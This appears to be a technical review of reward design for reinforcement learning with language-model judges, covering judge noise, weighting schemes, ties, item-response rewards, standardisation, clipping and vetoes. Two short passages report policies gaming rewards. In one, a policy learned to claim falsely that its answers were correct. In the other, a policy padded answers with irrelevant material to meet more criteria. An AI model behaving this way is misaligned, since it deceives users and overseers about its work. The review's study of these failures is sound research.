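Subtracting the group's mean reward also subtracts the group's mean error. In a group of G answers, that mean includes a 1/G share of each answer's own error, so the error that remains has variance σ²(1 − 1/G). Take an answer whose true reward is one standard deviation from the group's mean. The probability that its advantage has the correct sign is

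$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the true rewards within the group divided by the variance of the judge's error. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability.

In a group of eight, the denominator is 0.935. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the fraction is 1.07 and the probability is about 86%. At a ratio of 0.25, the probability falls to about 70%, so noise pushes about three in ten such answers in the wrong direction. This happens more often to answers closer to the mean, although their smaller advantages reduce the effect of each error.

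Suppose the true rewards for the travel plans in a group have a standard deviation of one point. By the formula, with two travellers, the direct rating would get the sign right 94% of the time and the sum of five dimensions 90%. With eight travellers, the figures would be 80% and 88%. This comparison assumes that both methods separate good plans from bad ones equally well. A method that spreads the plans' scores further apart could tolerate more noise, but the raw variances don't account for this.

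Zheng and colleagues add that real errors correlate across answers to the same prompt, and that this lowers the true probability. Whether it does depends on the kind of correlation. An error that raises every answer's score equally cancels out, but an error that depends on a difference between the answers, such as which traveller they discuss first, does not, and the policy can learn from it.

### Fixing the weights before scoring

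Zheng and colleagues' remedy, DECOMPR, sets each traveller's weight from the request alone, before the judge sees any plan. The idea comes from bargaining theory: a person who gives up more by joining the group should count for more. Measuring that sacrifice directly would mean planning a separate ideal trip for everyone, so DECOMPR uses the difficulty of each person's requirements as a substitute. A parser lists the firm requirements, the softer preferences and the conflicts with other travellers, and a fixed formula adds them up into a difficulty score d_i. The weights are then

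$$w_i = \frac{\exp(d_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(d_j/\tau)}$$

A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small one concentrates them on the traveller who is hardest to please.

In Zheng and colleagues' illustration, three travellers have difficulty scores of 5, 1 and 3, and τ is 2, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A plan satisfies them at 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 out of 1. Equal weights would give the plan a reward of 0.72, but DECOMPR gives it 0.55 because it least satisfies the traveller with the most demanding needs. The weights keep ratings steady, but they rest on a value judgement, since a traveller who lists more requirements automatically gets more influence.

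DECOMPR also changes how the pipeline estimates satisfaction. It evaluates the plan for one traveller at a time. It checks facts with software tools and requirements with code where it can, so the judge mainly assesses soft preferences and a short subjective checklist.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether steadier rewards train better policies by training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on 6,000 requests with each of four rewards. They evaluated the resulting models on 650 new tasks from MR-TravelBench, a benchmark that several of them had helped build.

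| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.17 | 48.11 |
| Direct rating | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Five dimensions, fixed weights | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| DECOMPR | 7.07 | 49.82 |

DECOMPR gave the best policy on both measures and was the only reward that improved fairness. The experiment doesn't show whether fixed weights caused this, because DECOMPR also used tool checks and evaluated each person separately. A run that kept those features but let the judge pick the weights would have isolated the effect of fixed weights.

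The other three rewards fit the noise theory poorly. Zheng and colleagues attribute the checklist's weak result to its unstable scores. But the sum of five dimensions was much steadier, and the policy trained on it scored only 0.03 higher on utility. The direct rating beat both. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that a single rating beat the itemised sum in medicine and science. The gaps in the travel-planning results are small, and the three trials per task repeated only the test, so new training runs might rank the three rewards differently.

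DECOMPR's lead over the direct rating on fairness rises from 2.7% on easy tasks to 11.2% on hard ones, but its lead on utility shrinks from 11.2% to 5.8%. Zheng and colleagues report that the advantage grows with difficulty, as their theory predicts, though this is true only for fairness.

### From travellers to dimensions of quality

The same formulas would apply to a judge that weighs accuracy, completeness and tone in an answer for one user. Here u_i would be the score on one dimension instead of one person's satisfaction, and weight drift would matter most for answers that are strong on one dimension and weak on another. This is an inference, because Zheng and colleagues tested only travel plans and present weight drift as a feature that distinguishes group tasks from single-user tasks.

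The analogy is weakest where different answers deserve different weights. All 55 rewordings of a plan had the same content, so any change in the weights between them was an error. But if one reply to a patient with chest pain doesn't mention an ambulance, that omission should outweigh everything else in the reply, whereas if all the replies mention one, clarity might reasonably decide their order. Designers want a judge to change its weights for this reason, and a fixed sum can't do so without an extra rule such as a veto. Zheng and colleagues measured only the noise in the weights behind a single rating, but those weights may also shift through sound judgement.

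### Whether item scores are independent

The variance formula assumes that errors about different travellers are independent. Designers of itemised rewards make the same assumption when they expect errors on separate criteria to cancel out. The halo effect breaks this assumption because a grader's general impression pushes the scores on every item in the same direction. Rao and Callison-Burch note that psychologists have documented the effect in human raters since 1920.

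Scores on different criteria can correlate without a halo effect, because good work tends to be good in several ways. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria across 210 attempts had pairwise correlations between 0.45 and 0.74, with a mean of about 0.60. According to the paper, the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities, not five. Each criterion still affected some decisions about whether to accept a piece of work, so a correlated criterion can still be useful.

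Detecting a halo effect requires removing the part of the correlation between scores that real quality explains. In Sunkavalli's essay study, the median correlation that remained among a judge's five scores fell from 0.31 when a single call produced all five to 0.16 when each score had its own call, and five of the six judges improved. On two sets of essays that trained raters had also marked, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human rater.

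Correlations of this size remove much of the benefit of averaging. If errors on k equally weighted items have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Bigr)\rho\right)$$

For five independent items, this is 0.20σ². Treating Sunkavalli's leftover correlations as correlations between errors gives 0.45σ² for scores from one call and 0.33σ² for scores from separate calls. On that assumption, five items judged together would make the total about as stable as two independent items would, and five judged separately about as stable as three.

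Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a model from educational testing to account for the overall quality of each answer, then checks whether verdicts on different criteria still depend on each other. Among the pairs of criteria with the most similar wording, the share with dependent verdicts was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than expected by chance. A designer can reduce this dependence by merging near-duplicate criteria, but not by changing how the pipeline calls the judge.

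Judging each criterion in a separate call also prevents the other criteria from influencing the verdict. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) states that a judge should give the same verdict on a criterion whatever other criteria appear beside it, and calls any departure from this ideal "rubric interference".

Judging each criterion in a separate call doesn't reliably make the verdicts more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch found little of the gain that Pan and colleagues had reported. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve judges compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Separate calls made little difference on average when the judges gave only verdicts, but lowered every judge's agreement with human annotators when the judges also had to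 explain themselves.

The tasks differed in ways that may matter. Pan and colleagues' judges checked one answer against specific requirements, whereas Mikhailov and colleagues' judges chose between two responses on broad qualities such as naturalness. A halo may also do little harm in the second task, because a judge that let its overall favourite win on every criterion would seldom have contradicted the human annotators outright. The annotators preferred one response on one criterion and the other on another in only 10.2% of the comparisons, partly because they declared so many ties.

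The accuracy results also don't contradict Sunkavalli's. Separate calls can make a judge's mistakes less correlated without making them less frequent. Single verdicts would then be no more accurate, but their sum, which the policy trains on, would vary less.

### Steadying a single rating

Asking the judge several times and combining its answers can reduce the noise in a single rating, but this takes many calls when two responses are close in quality. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good responses to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-vote result with 95% probability, and 15 for the least stable tasks.

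Repeating a rating also doesn't remove some errors. Gemini gave each travel plan the same rating every time it was given the same text, so repeating the call would not have removed any of the variation caused by rewording. Zheng and colleagues point out that averaging many ratings converges on the judge's own average weights, which may not be the weights the designers wanted. Sunkavalli found that scoring essays repeatedly made a judge more consistent but brought its scores no closer to the human marks.

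In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper method in training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on Gunjal and colleagues' medical and scientific questions, with rubric-guided ratings as the reward. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339 after, depending only on the choice of judge. They then combined two judges in each run.

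Their confidence weighting uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible rating before it writes one down. If judge j gives rating k the probability p_j(k), its expected rating and its confidence are

$$E_j = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_j(k), \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1 + \operatorname{Var}_j}$$

Var_j is the variance of the rating under those probabilities. The reward is the average of the expected ratings, weighted by confidence and divided by 5. Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, while the other gives equal probability to a 2 and a 5. The second judge's expected rating is 3.5, its variance is 2.25 and its confidence is 0.31. The weighted average is 3.88, which is closer to the certain judge's 4 than the plain average of 3.75 is.

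The other mechanism, drop-on-disagreement, keeps the policy from learning from answers on which the judges differ too much. For the medical questions, the limit was 30% of the scale's range, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. When the gap is larger, the pipeline replaces that answer's reward with the mean reward of the other answers in its group, which makes its advantage zero.

| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
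|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.339 | 0.406 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weighting | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, both mechanisms | 0.364 | 0.412 |

Plain averaging and confidence weighting together beat the best single judge by 2.5 points on HealthBench, but neither beat it on its own. The 0.6-point lead on GPQA-Diamond was not statistically significant over five training runs. GPT-4o mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, but the combined method also came first when a judge from another model family regraded the answers.

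Small changes to the method had large effects. With the same two judges but whole-number ratings instead of confidence weighting, dropping disputed answers gave 0.295 on HealthBench, lower than using either judge alone. Measuring confidence by the probability of the most likely rating, instead of by the variance, produced a policy worse than the untrained model. Liu and colleagues also chose the 30% limit using a sample of HealthBench prompts. A 35% limit removed just 2% of answers but scored 4.1 points lower than no limit. Such a large drop from so few removals suggests that chance differences between training runs were large enough to account for some of the gains.

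Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities over a set of permitted answers. On the verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. A filter that removes answers on which judges disagree lets shared mistakes like these into training. It can also remove good evidence, because the disputed answers may include some where only one judge detected a safety problem, as Liu and colleagues warn.

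## Rewards measured on the same answers: ties and unequal influence

GRPO uses only the differences between rewards, so a group of answers with equal rewards provides no learning signal. Partial ties also lose information. If six of eight answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, the six get the same positive advantage, even if some are much better than others.

### Ties in single ratings

Judges tend to use only a few points of a rating scale, mostly near the top, so many answers get the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The scale ran from 0 to 100, but GPT-5 used only about 20 values. As a result, 66.5% of the pairs of answers tied, compared with 16.1% under the reference scores that came with the data.

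Landesberg studied best-of-n selection, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest rating, and did not train a policy. Like GRPO, best-of-n selection depends on how the ratings differ between answers to the same prompt. The judge's ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across the whole dataset, but only at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. About 74% of the variance in the ratings was between prompts, and GRPO ignores that part. Choosing the top-rated answer achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. A team that checked this judge only by its overall correlation would probably overestimate its value as a reward.

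The judge, GPT-5, could often tell tied answers apart when it compared them directly. In 3,662 pairs, the ratings tied but the reference scores differed. When shown both answers together, GPT-5 preferred one of them in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. The rating format therefore caused much of the information loss. Rounding the ratings to 20 levels changed almost nothing, but they already took only about 20 values, so this result does little to support Landesberg's argument that coarse scoring is not the full explanation.

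### Ties in itemised sums

Two answers tie under a weighted sum if they meet the same criteria, or if they meet different criteria with the same total weight. Ties become more common as the policy improves and more of its answers meet the whole rubric. In a training run reported in October 2026, all eight answers earned full rubric credit in 41.2% of prompt groups. The policy in that run also learned to claim falsely that its answers were correct.

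Many criteria get the same verdict for every answer in a group, so they don't help separate the answers. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, this was true of 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the policy and the dataset. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten criteria, only two to five of those criteria may therefore contribute to the differences in reward within a group.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how often rewards tied during the training of two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on Gunjal and colleagues' medical and scientific questions. Each policy wrote eight answers per question, and the judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. When the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion in a separate call, 26% to 38% of pairs of answers tied, and all eight rewards were equal in 3% to 8% of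 groups. These rates are lower than Landesberg's, but the answers and judges differed, so the studies don't show that itemised sums tie less often than single ratings.

Judging the whole rubric in one call caused many more ties when the smaller judge graded science answers. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, the share of tied pairs rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the share of groups whose eight rewards were all equal rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. The smaller judge marked more criteria as met when it graded them all together, particularly those early in the list. This probably caused many of the extra ties, since a judge that passes nearly everything gives most answers similar scores. The larger judge's verdicts and tie rates changed much less.

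### Rewarding the pattern of verdicts

A method from educational testing can separate answers with the same total score. If two students each get one question right, but one student's question was much harder, their results give different evidence about their ability. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* applies this idea to rubrics in a method called Rubric Response Theory (RRT).

RRT gives each criterion j two parameters. Its difficulty, b_j, is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting it. Its discrimination, a_j, is how sharply that chance rises as quality improves. An answer of quality z meets the criterion with probability

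$$P_j(z) = \Phi\bigl(a_j(z-b_j)\bigr)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. RRT also assumes that quality follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². It then looks for the quality that best explains all the verdicts together:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z\left[\sum_{j\ \text{met}}\log P_j(z) + \sum_{j\ \text{missed}}\log\bigl(1-P_j(z)\bigr) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

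This estimate replaces the weighted sum as the reward. For example, suppose two criteria have equal written weights, both have a discrimination of 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 2. σ² is 1, and the policy writes four answers.

| Criteria met | Weighted sum | Advantage | RRT reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | +1.41 | 1.39 | +1.34 |
| Only the hard one | 0.5 | 0 | 0.62 | +0.20 |
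| Only the easy one | 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| Neither | 0 | −1.41 | −0.52 | −1.47 |

The weighted sum gives the two middle answers the same score. RRT ranks the one that met the hard criterion higher, because an answer of average quality would meet that criterion only about 2% of the time. Their advantages differ only a little, so breaking the tie changes the update only slightly.

An answer that meets only the harder of two criteria can score lower than one that meets only the easier. If the difficulties are −2 and 0, almost every answer meets the easier criterion, so missing it is strong evidence of a bad answer. An answer that meets only the easier criterion then gets −0.43, and one that meets only the harder criterion gets −0.62. RRT gives unexpected verdicts the most influence, whether good or bad.

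RRT's reward depends on how unexpected a verdict is and does not use the written weights, so a criterion's influence may not match its importance. In the chest-pain example, leaving out the referral to emergency care would lower an answer's reward a lot if nearly every answer included it, but less if the policy often left it out. The designers could not correct this by raising the referral's weight, so they lose much of the control that makes itemised rewards attractive.

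The paper's theoretical argument for RRT is about signal strength, meaning how much the expected reward changes with quality compared to how much the reward varies by chance. Under RRT's assumptions, the best weight for each criterion changes with the quality of the answer, so if two criteria have different parameters, no fixed set of weights is best at every level. If RRT used the logistic curve, another common choice in educational testing, instead of Φ, it would rank answers by the total discrimination of the criteria they met, which is another weighted sum.

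RRT estimates the parameters by training a separate network to predict them from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and updates this network with new verdicts as the policy changes. The predictions are rough, with a correlation between 0.38 and 0.48 between a criterion's predicted difficulty and how often answers failed it.

The paper first compared the two rewards on the same answers, in groups of eight.

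| Dataset and reward | Tied pairs | Share of variance within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weighted sum | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Medical, RRT | 3.6% | 17.5% |
| Science, weighted sum | 20.6% | 17.6% |
| Science, RRT | 19.1% | 24.1% |

The last column shows the share of total reward variance that lies between answers to the same prompt, which is the only part GRPO uses. RRT increased this share on both datasets but removed few of the ties in science. Answers with identical verdicts still tie under RRT, and they probably account for most of the remaining ties.

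More variance within prompts is useful only if it reflects real differences between answers. The researchers tested this by having the judge repeat its verdicts. The share of answer pairs that stayed separate and kept their order was 5.4 percentage points higher with RRT than with the weighted sum. This version of RRT fitted its parameters directly to the verdicts instead of predicting those parameters from text. RRT also did better when the researchers added errors to particular criteria, but the plain proportion of criteria met did slightly better when errors affected all criteria equally or favoured long answers.

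The main training test used Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the judge. Averaged over four datasets, training with the weighted sum raised the proportion of criteria met by 2.4 points, while RRT raised it by about 4.1. This 1.7-point advantage did not appear with the other two policies, where RRT scored 0.2 points lower than the weighted sum in one case and 0.1 higher in the other. Each result comes from one training run, so chance could explain much of the difference. RRT produced shorter answers with all three policies, so its gain did not come from longer answers.

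Even the gain with Qwen3.5-4B probably didn't come from breaking ties alone. Two simpler versions of RRT gave every criterion the same discrimination and calculated its difficulty from how often answers met it. They still used the pattern of verdicts, but scored within about 0.2 points of the weighted sum. The gain appeared only when the network predicted both discrimination and difficulty from text.

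RRT can also save money by judging only some of the criteria. A criterion is most informative when answers have an even chance of meeting it, so the pipeline estimates the answers' quality from the verdicts so far and next picks the criterion closest to that even chance. Judging half the criteria this way shortened each training step by 24% to 29%, but the resulting policy lost nearly all of RRT's advantage, scoring within 0.1 points of one trained on the full weighted sum.

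### Do fewer ties produce a better policy?

Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler way to reduce ties: they kept the itemised sum but had the judge score each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The finer scale reduced the proportion of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge that took no part in training, then scored the trained policies. Those trained with the finer scale had the higher average score in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight where GPT-OSS-20B had been the training judge.

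The finer scores weren't consistently more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B, they agreed less well with the scores of three stronger models in all four settings, even though training on them usually produced the better policy. The additional differences between answers' scores may have made up for the lower accuracy. But many of the gains were small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

Another experiment from Zhang and colleagues had the opposite result. The judge either wrote out its reasoning before each yes-or-no verdict or gave the verdict first. The table shows the results for the smaller judge. HealthBench was the test for medicine, and ResearchQA, a set of research questions, was the test for science.

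| Policy and subject | Tied pairs, explanation first | Tied pairs, verdict first | Test score, explanation first | Test score, verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 36.3% | 43.7% | 0.140 | 0.153 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 32.5% | 33.9% | 0.371 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 38.0% | 45.5% | 0.260 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 26.3% | 33.6% | 0.558 | 0.572 |

Giving the verdict first caused more ties in every case, but the resulting policy always scored higher. The same was true on test questions held back from the training sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken explanation and then choose a verdict to fit it. If so, giving the verdict first avoided some errors that did more harm than the extra ties, which don't favour either answer, because a mistaken difference in reward trains the policy towards the wrong one.

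The most extreme case was GPT-OSS-20B giving verdicts without explanations. When it judged Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions this way, 69.4% of pairs tied and all eight rewards were equal in 38.8% of groups. When it explained its verdicts first, the figures were 34.8% and 6.2%. The HealthBench scores were nearly identical, at 0.262 without explanations and 0.261 with them. The tie rates cover only the first 80 steps of one run per setting, so the difference may have narrowed later. Ties waste computation, but a lower tie rate doesn't by itself show that a reward is better.

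### Equal weights, unequal influence

Rewards that don't tie can still rank answers in an order the designers didn't intend. A fixed formula prevents the drift that Zheng and colleagues measured in a judge's weights, but the formula's weights don't fully determine how much each criterion affects the ranking.

The number of criteria for each quality also affects how much that quality influences the reward. If a rubric has eight criteria about coverage and two about brevity, all with equal weights, coverage makes up 80% of the total. The designers may never have chosen that ratio. They may have written more criteria about coverage only because a subject offers more facts to list than ways to be brief.

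Averaging the two dimensions equally gives more influence to the dimension whose scores vary more, so it only seems to solve this. The table compares the advantages that four answers would get from three formulas. The last formula standardises each dimension within the group, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, before averaging.

| Answer | Coverage | Brevity | Sum of all criteria | Equal average | Standardised average |
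|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | +1.41 | −0.78 | +0.83 |
| B | 5 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0 | +1.18 | +1.15 |
| C | 4 of 8 | 2 of 2 | −1.41 | +0.78 | −0.83 |
| D | 7 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0 | −1.18 | −1.15 |

The sum puts A first, although A has the lowest possible brevity score. Equal averaging puts both brief answers ahead of both long ones, so C ranks above A despite having half its coverage. Brevity has more influence on this average because its scores range from 0 to 1, while coverage scores range only from 0.5 to 1. Standardising gives the two dimensions the same spread. B still comes first, but A's complete coverage now puts it ahead of C.

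### Standardising each dimension

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, observed the effect of dimensions having unequal influence during training. They trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward, and had GPT-5.4 sort the criteria into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. The total reward kept rising while communication style stopped improving. Within that dimension, conciseness scores fell steadily because the policy listed irrelevant or repetitive material to meet more of the other criteria. The policy's results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, improved at first and then declined.

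Their remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation, uses the standardised average from the last column of the table. If the rubric for a prompt covers D dimensions, and r_{i,d} is answer i's score on dimension d, the combined score is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{r_{i,d}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

Here μ_d and σ_d are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension's scores in the group. GRPO then standardises the combined scores as usual. The method needs no extra judging because it uses the same verdicts as the sum.

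Xia and colleagues compared it with the plain sum and with rubric dropout, which omits a random part of the rubric from each reward calculation. They averaged test scores over the last third of training, when they expected the policy to exploit the rubric most.

| Benchmark | Plain sum | Better of two dropout rates | Standardised dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
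| GPQA-Diamond | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

The standardised version scored highest on all four, though it barely beat dropout on HealthBench. The medical rubrics were already the most evenly balanced, so standardising had less imbalance to correct. Faster learning doesn't explain the gains, because the total rubric reward rose at almost the same rate as with the plain sum. On Arena-Hard, the final policy's answers were also 13% shorter.

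Training on a simple average of the dimensions scored 64.8 on Arena-Hard, lower than the plain sum. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the dimensions with widely spread scores, as in the worked example. They don't report measuring each dimension's influence directly, but the result shows that equal written weights can make training worse.

Training on a single overall score, from a reward model that had learned from human preferences and used no rubric, did better still on chat, reaching 77.1 on Arena-Hard. Adding the rubric total to the preference model's score raised the result to 78.1. The best result, 79.6, came from averaging the rubric dimensions with only the part of the preference score that they could not predict. Balancing a rubric can't add qualities that its criteria leave out, and the preference model seems to have supplied some of them here.

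### Clipping extreme scores

The judge's confidence also affects a criterion's influence when a pipeline uses graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't. Suppose these averages are 0.9 and 0.1 for one criterion, and 0.6 and 0.4 for another. The gains are 0.8 and 0.2, so with equal weights the first criterion has four times the influence of the second.

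Dividing each criterion's scores by its gain would give the criteria equal influence, but it would also magnify the judge's errors. With a gain of 0.2, every error becomes five times as large. The paper tried this correction with Mistral-7B as the judge, using known labels to calculate the gains exactly. On PointRubric, a dataset with a label for every criterion, the proportion of groups with their answers in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

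Standardising by the spread of the scores, as Xia and colleagues do, limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose eight answers are equally brief, and the judge wrongly fails one of them on brevity. That mistake is then the only variation in the dimension, and standardising gives the failed answer a score of −2.65. A real difference in coverage that splits the group in half gives scores of only +1 and −1. The small constant that prevents division by zero has almost no effect here. Standardising is therefore riskiest when the answers hardly differ on a dimension and the judge is unreliable.

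*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* proposes limiting extreme scores instead of making the gains equal. For each prompt, its method, Dual-Center Clipping, pools the judge's scores for every answer and criterion, divides them into a low and a high cluster, and uses the clusters' medians as limits. If the medians are −4 and 6, a score of 15 becomes 6, a score of −9 becomes −4, and a score of 2 doesn't change. Two answers' scores on any criterion can then differ by at most 10 points before weighting.

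On PointRubric, clipping raised the proportion of groups in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 77.2% with Mistral-7B as the judge, and from 84.9% to 85.4% with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B. On a second, harder dataset, clipping raised the proportion from 37.0% to 42.1% with the stronger judge. Converting the scores to yes-or-no verdicts put only 31.4% of groups in exactly the right order on PointRubric with Mistral-7B, partly because it caused many ties.

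The paper also reports that weighting criteria by their official importance often failed to improve the ranking. This is weak evidence against such weights, because the paper defined the correct order by the number of criteria met. A formula that gives important criteria more weight will sometimes rank answers differently even if every verdict is right.

The training results favoured clipping more clearly. The paper trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, repeating each run with three random seeds. On WritingBench, a writing benchmark with its own scoring model, the policy scored 43.3 before training. It reached 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with scores converted to probabilities, and 52.2 with clipping. The variation between seeds was less than half a point. The comparison left out the yes-or-no verdicts that most itemised rewards use. Clipping would do little for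 those because they have no extreme values to limit.

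## Virtual try-on and other pipelines that subtract for errors

Standardising and clipping change how much each criterion counts, but designers want some serious faults to lower the reward directly. They can use a penalty, a veto or a gate. Suppose an answer has earned credit s, between 0 and 1. A penalty subtracts an amount p, so the reward is s − p. A veto sets the reward to 0. A gate multiplies the credit by a factor g between 0 and 1, so the reward is g × s.

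| Answer | Credit | Serious fault | Penalty of 0.3 | Veto | Gate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.4 | yes | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.5 | no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the penalty, A still comes first because its other credit outweighs the deduction for its fault, which is compensation again. The veto and the gate both put C first. The gate also keeps A above B, but the veto ties them, so under the veto the policy can't learn that A is otherwise the better answer.

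A veto does the most harm to training when every answer in a group has the fault, because all the rewards are then zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Subtracting 0.3 from every reward, or halving them all, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so the policy still learns from the rest of each answer.

A veto can also cover only part of the reward. Singh, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *OG-Rank*, trained a small model to rank the orders a clinician might sign after seeing a patient. GPT-5 gave yes-or-no verdicts on criteria in five dimensions. If r_m is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets in dimension m, the reward R is

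$$R = \sum_m w_m S_m, \qquad S_m = \begin{cases} -3 & \text{if a veto criterion fails} \\ 6r_m - 3 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The weights are 3 for the decision itself, 2 for safety and 1.5 for each of the other three dimensions, and a perfect answer scores 28.5. An answer that fails one of four equally weighted safety criteria but is otherwise perfect scores 25.5 if the criterion is ordinary and 16.5 if it carries a veto. Even with the veto, it scores higher than a perfectly safe answer that fails every criterion for the decision, which gets 10.5. A veto inside one dimension therefore acts as a large penalty, and it would have to apply to the total to rule out the unsafe answer.

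Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so if only one answer in an otherwise tied group has a fault, that answer gets the same advantage however many points it loses. The same is true of a lone low rating. Singh and colleagues subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so a larger deduction causes a larger update.

### Counting mistakes in pictures

*When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge's search for faults can supply the whole reward. The policy is a 12-billion-parameter image generator for virtual try-on, which takes a photograph of a person and a picture of a garment and produces an image of the person wearing the garment. Cloth can hang in many ways, so there is no single correct image on which to base a rubric. Mistakes such as a sleeve of the wrong length, a smeared pattern or an altered face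 are easier to name.

They trained the policy with four rewards, using GPT-5 mini as the judge and 12 images for each pair of photographs. In direct scoring, the judge gave one overall number from 0 to 1. Its instructions told it to score five dimensions first: the garment's fit and placement, its colour and pattern, realism, lighting, and whether the person and background stayed the same. Only the overall number became the reward. Direct scoring was therefore much closer to a rubric-guided rating than to a rubric-free one.

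For the itemised reward, a model wrote 18 to 30 criteria for each pair of photographs, including 8 to 12 general faults with negative weights. The judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, and the formula was

$$R = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\text{weights of criteria met} - \text{penalties for faults found}}{\text{total of the positive weights}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the positive weights are 5, 3 and 2, and a duplicated arm costs 4. An image that meets all three criteria but has an extra arm scores 0.6. An image with the right number of arms that meets only the most important criterion scores 0.5, so the image with three arms wins.

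The other two rewards counted errors. In the explicit version, the judge listed every error with a severity, and code turned the list into a reward. In the implicit version, the judge was instructed to count the errors in each dimension but report a score from 0 to 1 instead of the count. The score was supposed to fall with each error and approach zero for a catastrophic one, such as the wrong type of garment. The reward was the average of the five scores. The judge also wrote short labels for the errors, but these didn't affect the reward.

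Ikezogwo and colleagues compared the trained policies using another error count, in which a major error counts as 5, a minor one counts as 1, and lower totals are better. A stronger judge, GPT-5, lists the errors in several images of the same pair, merges them into a shared list and rechecks each image against it. They repeated the test for worn garments with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge from another model family.

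| Reward | Garment laid flat | Garment worn by a model | Worn, Qwen as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.02 | 5.49 | 7.11 |
| Direct score | 5.37 | 5.28 | 5.55 |
| Itemised rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 | 5.91 |
| Explicit error list | 6.03 | 5.72 | not tested |
| Implicit error count | 5.31 | 5.20 | 5.38 |

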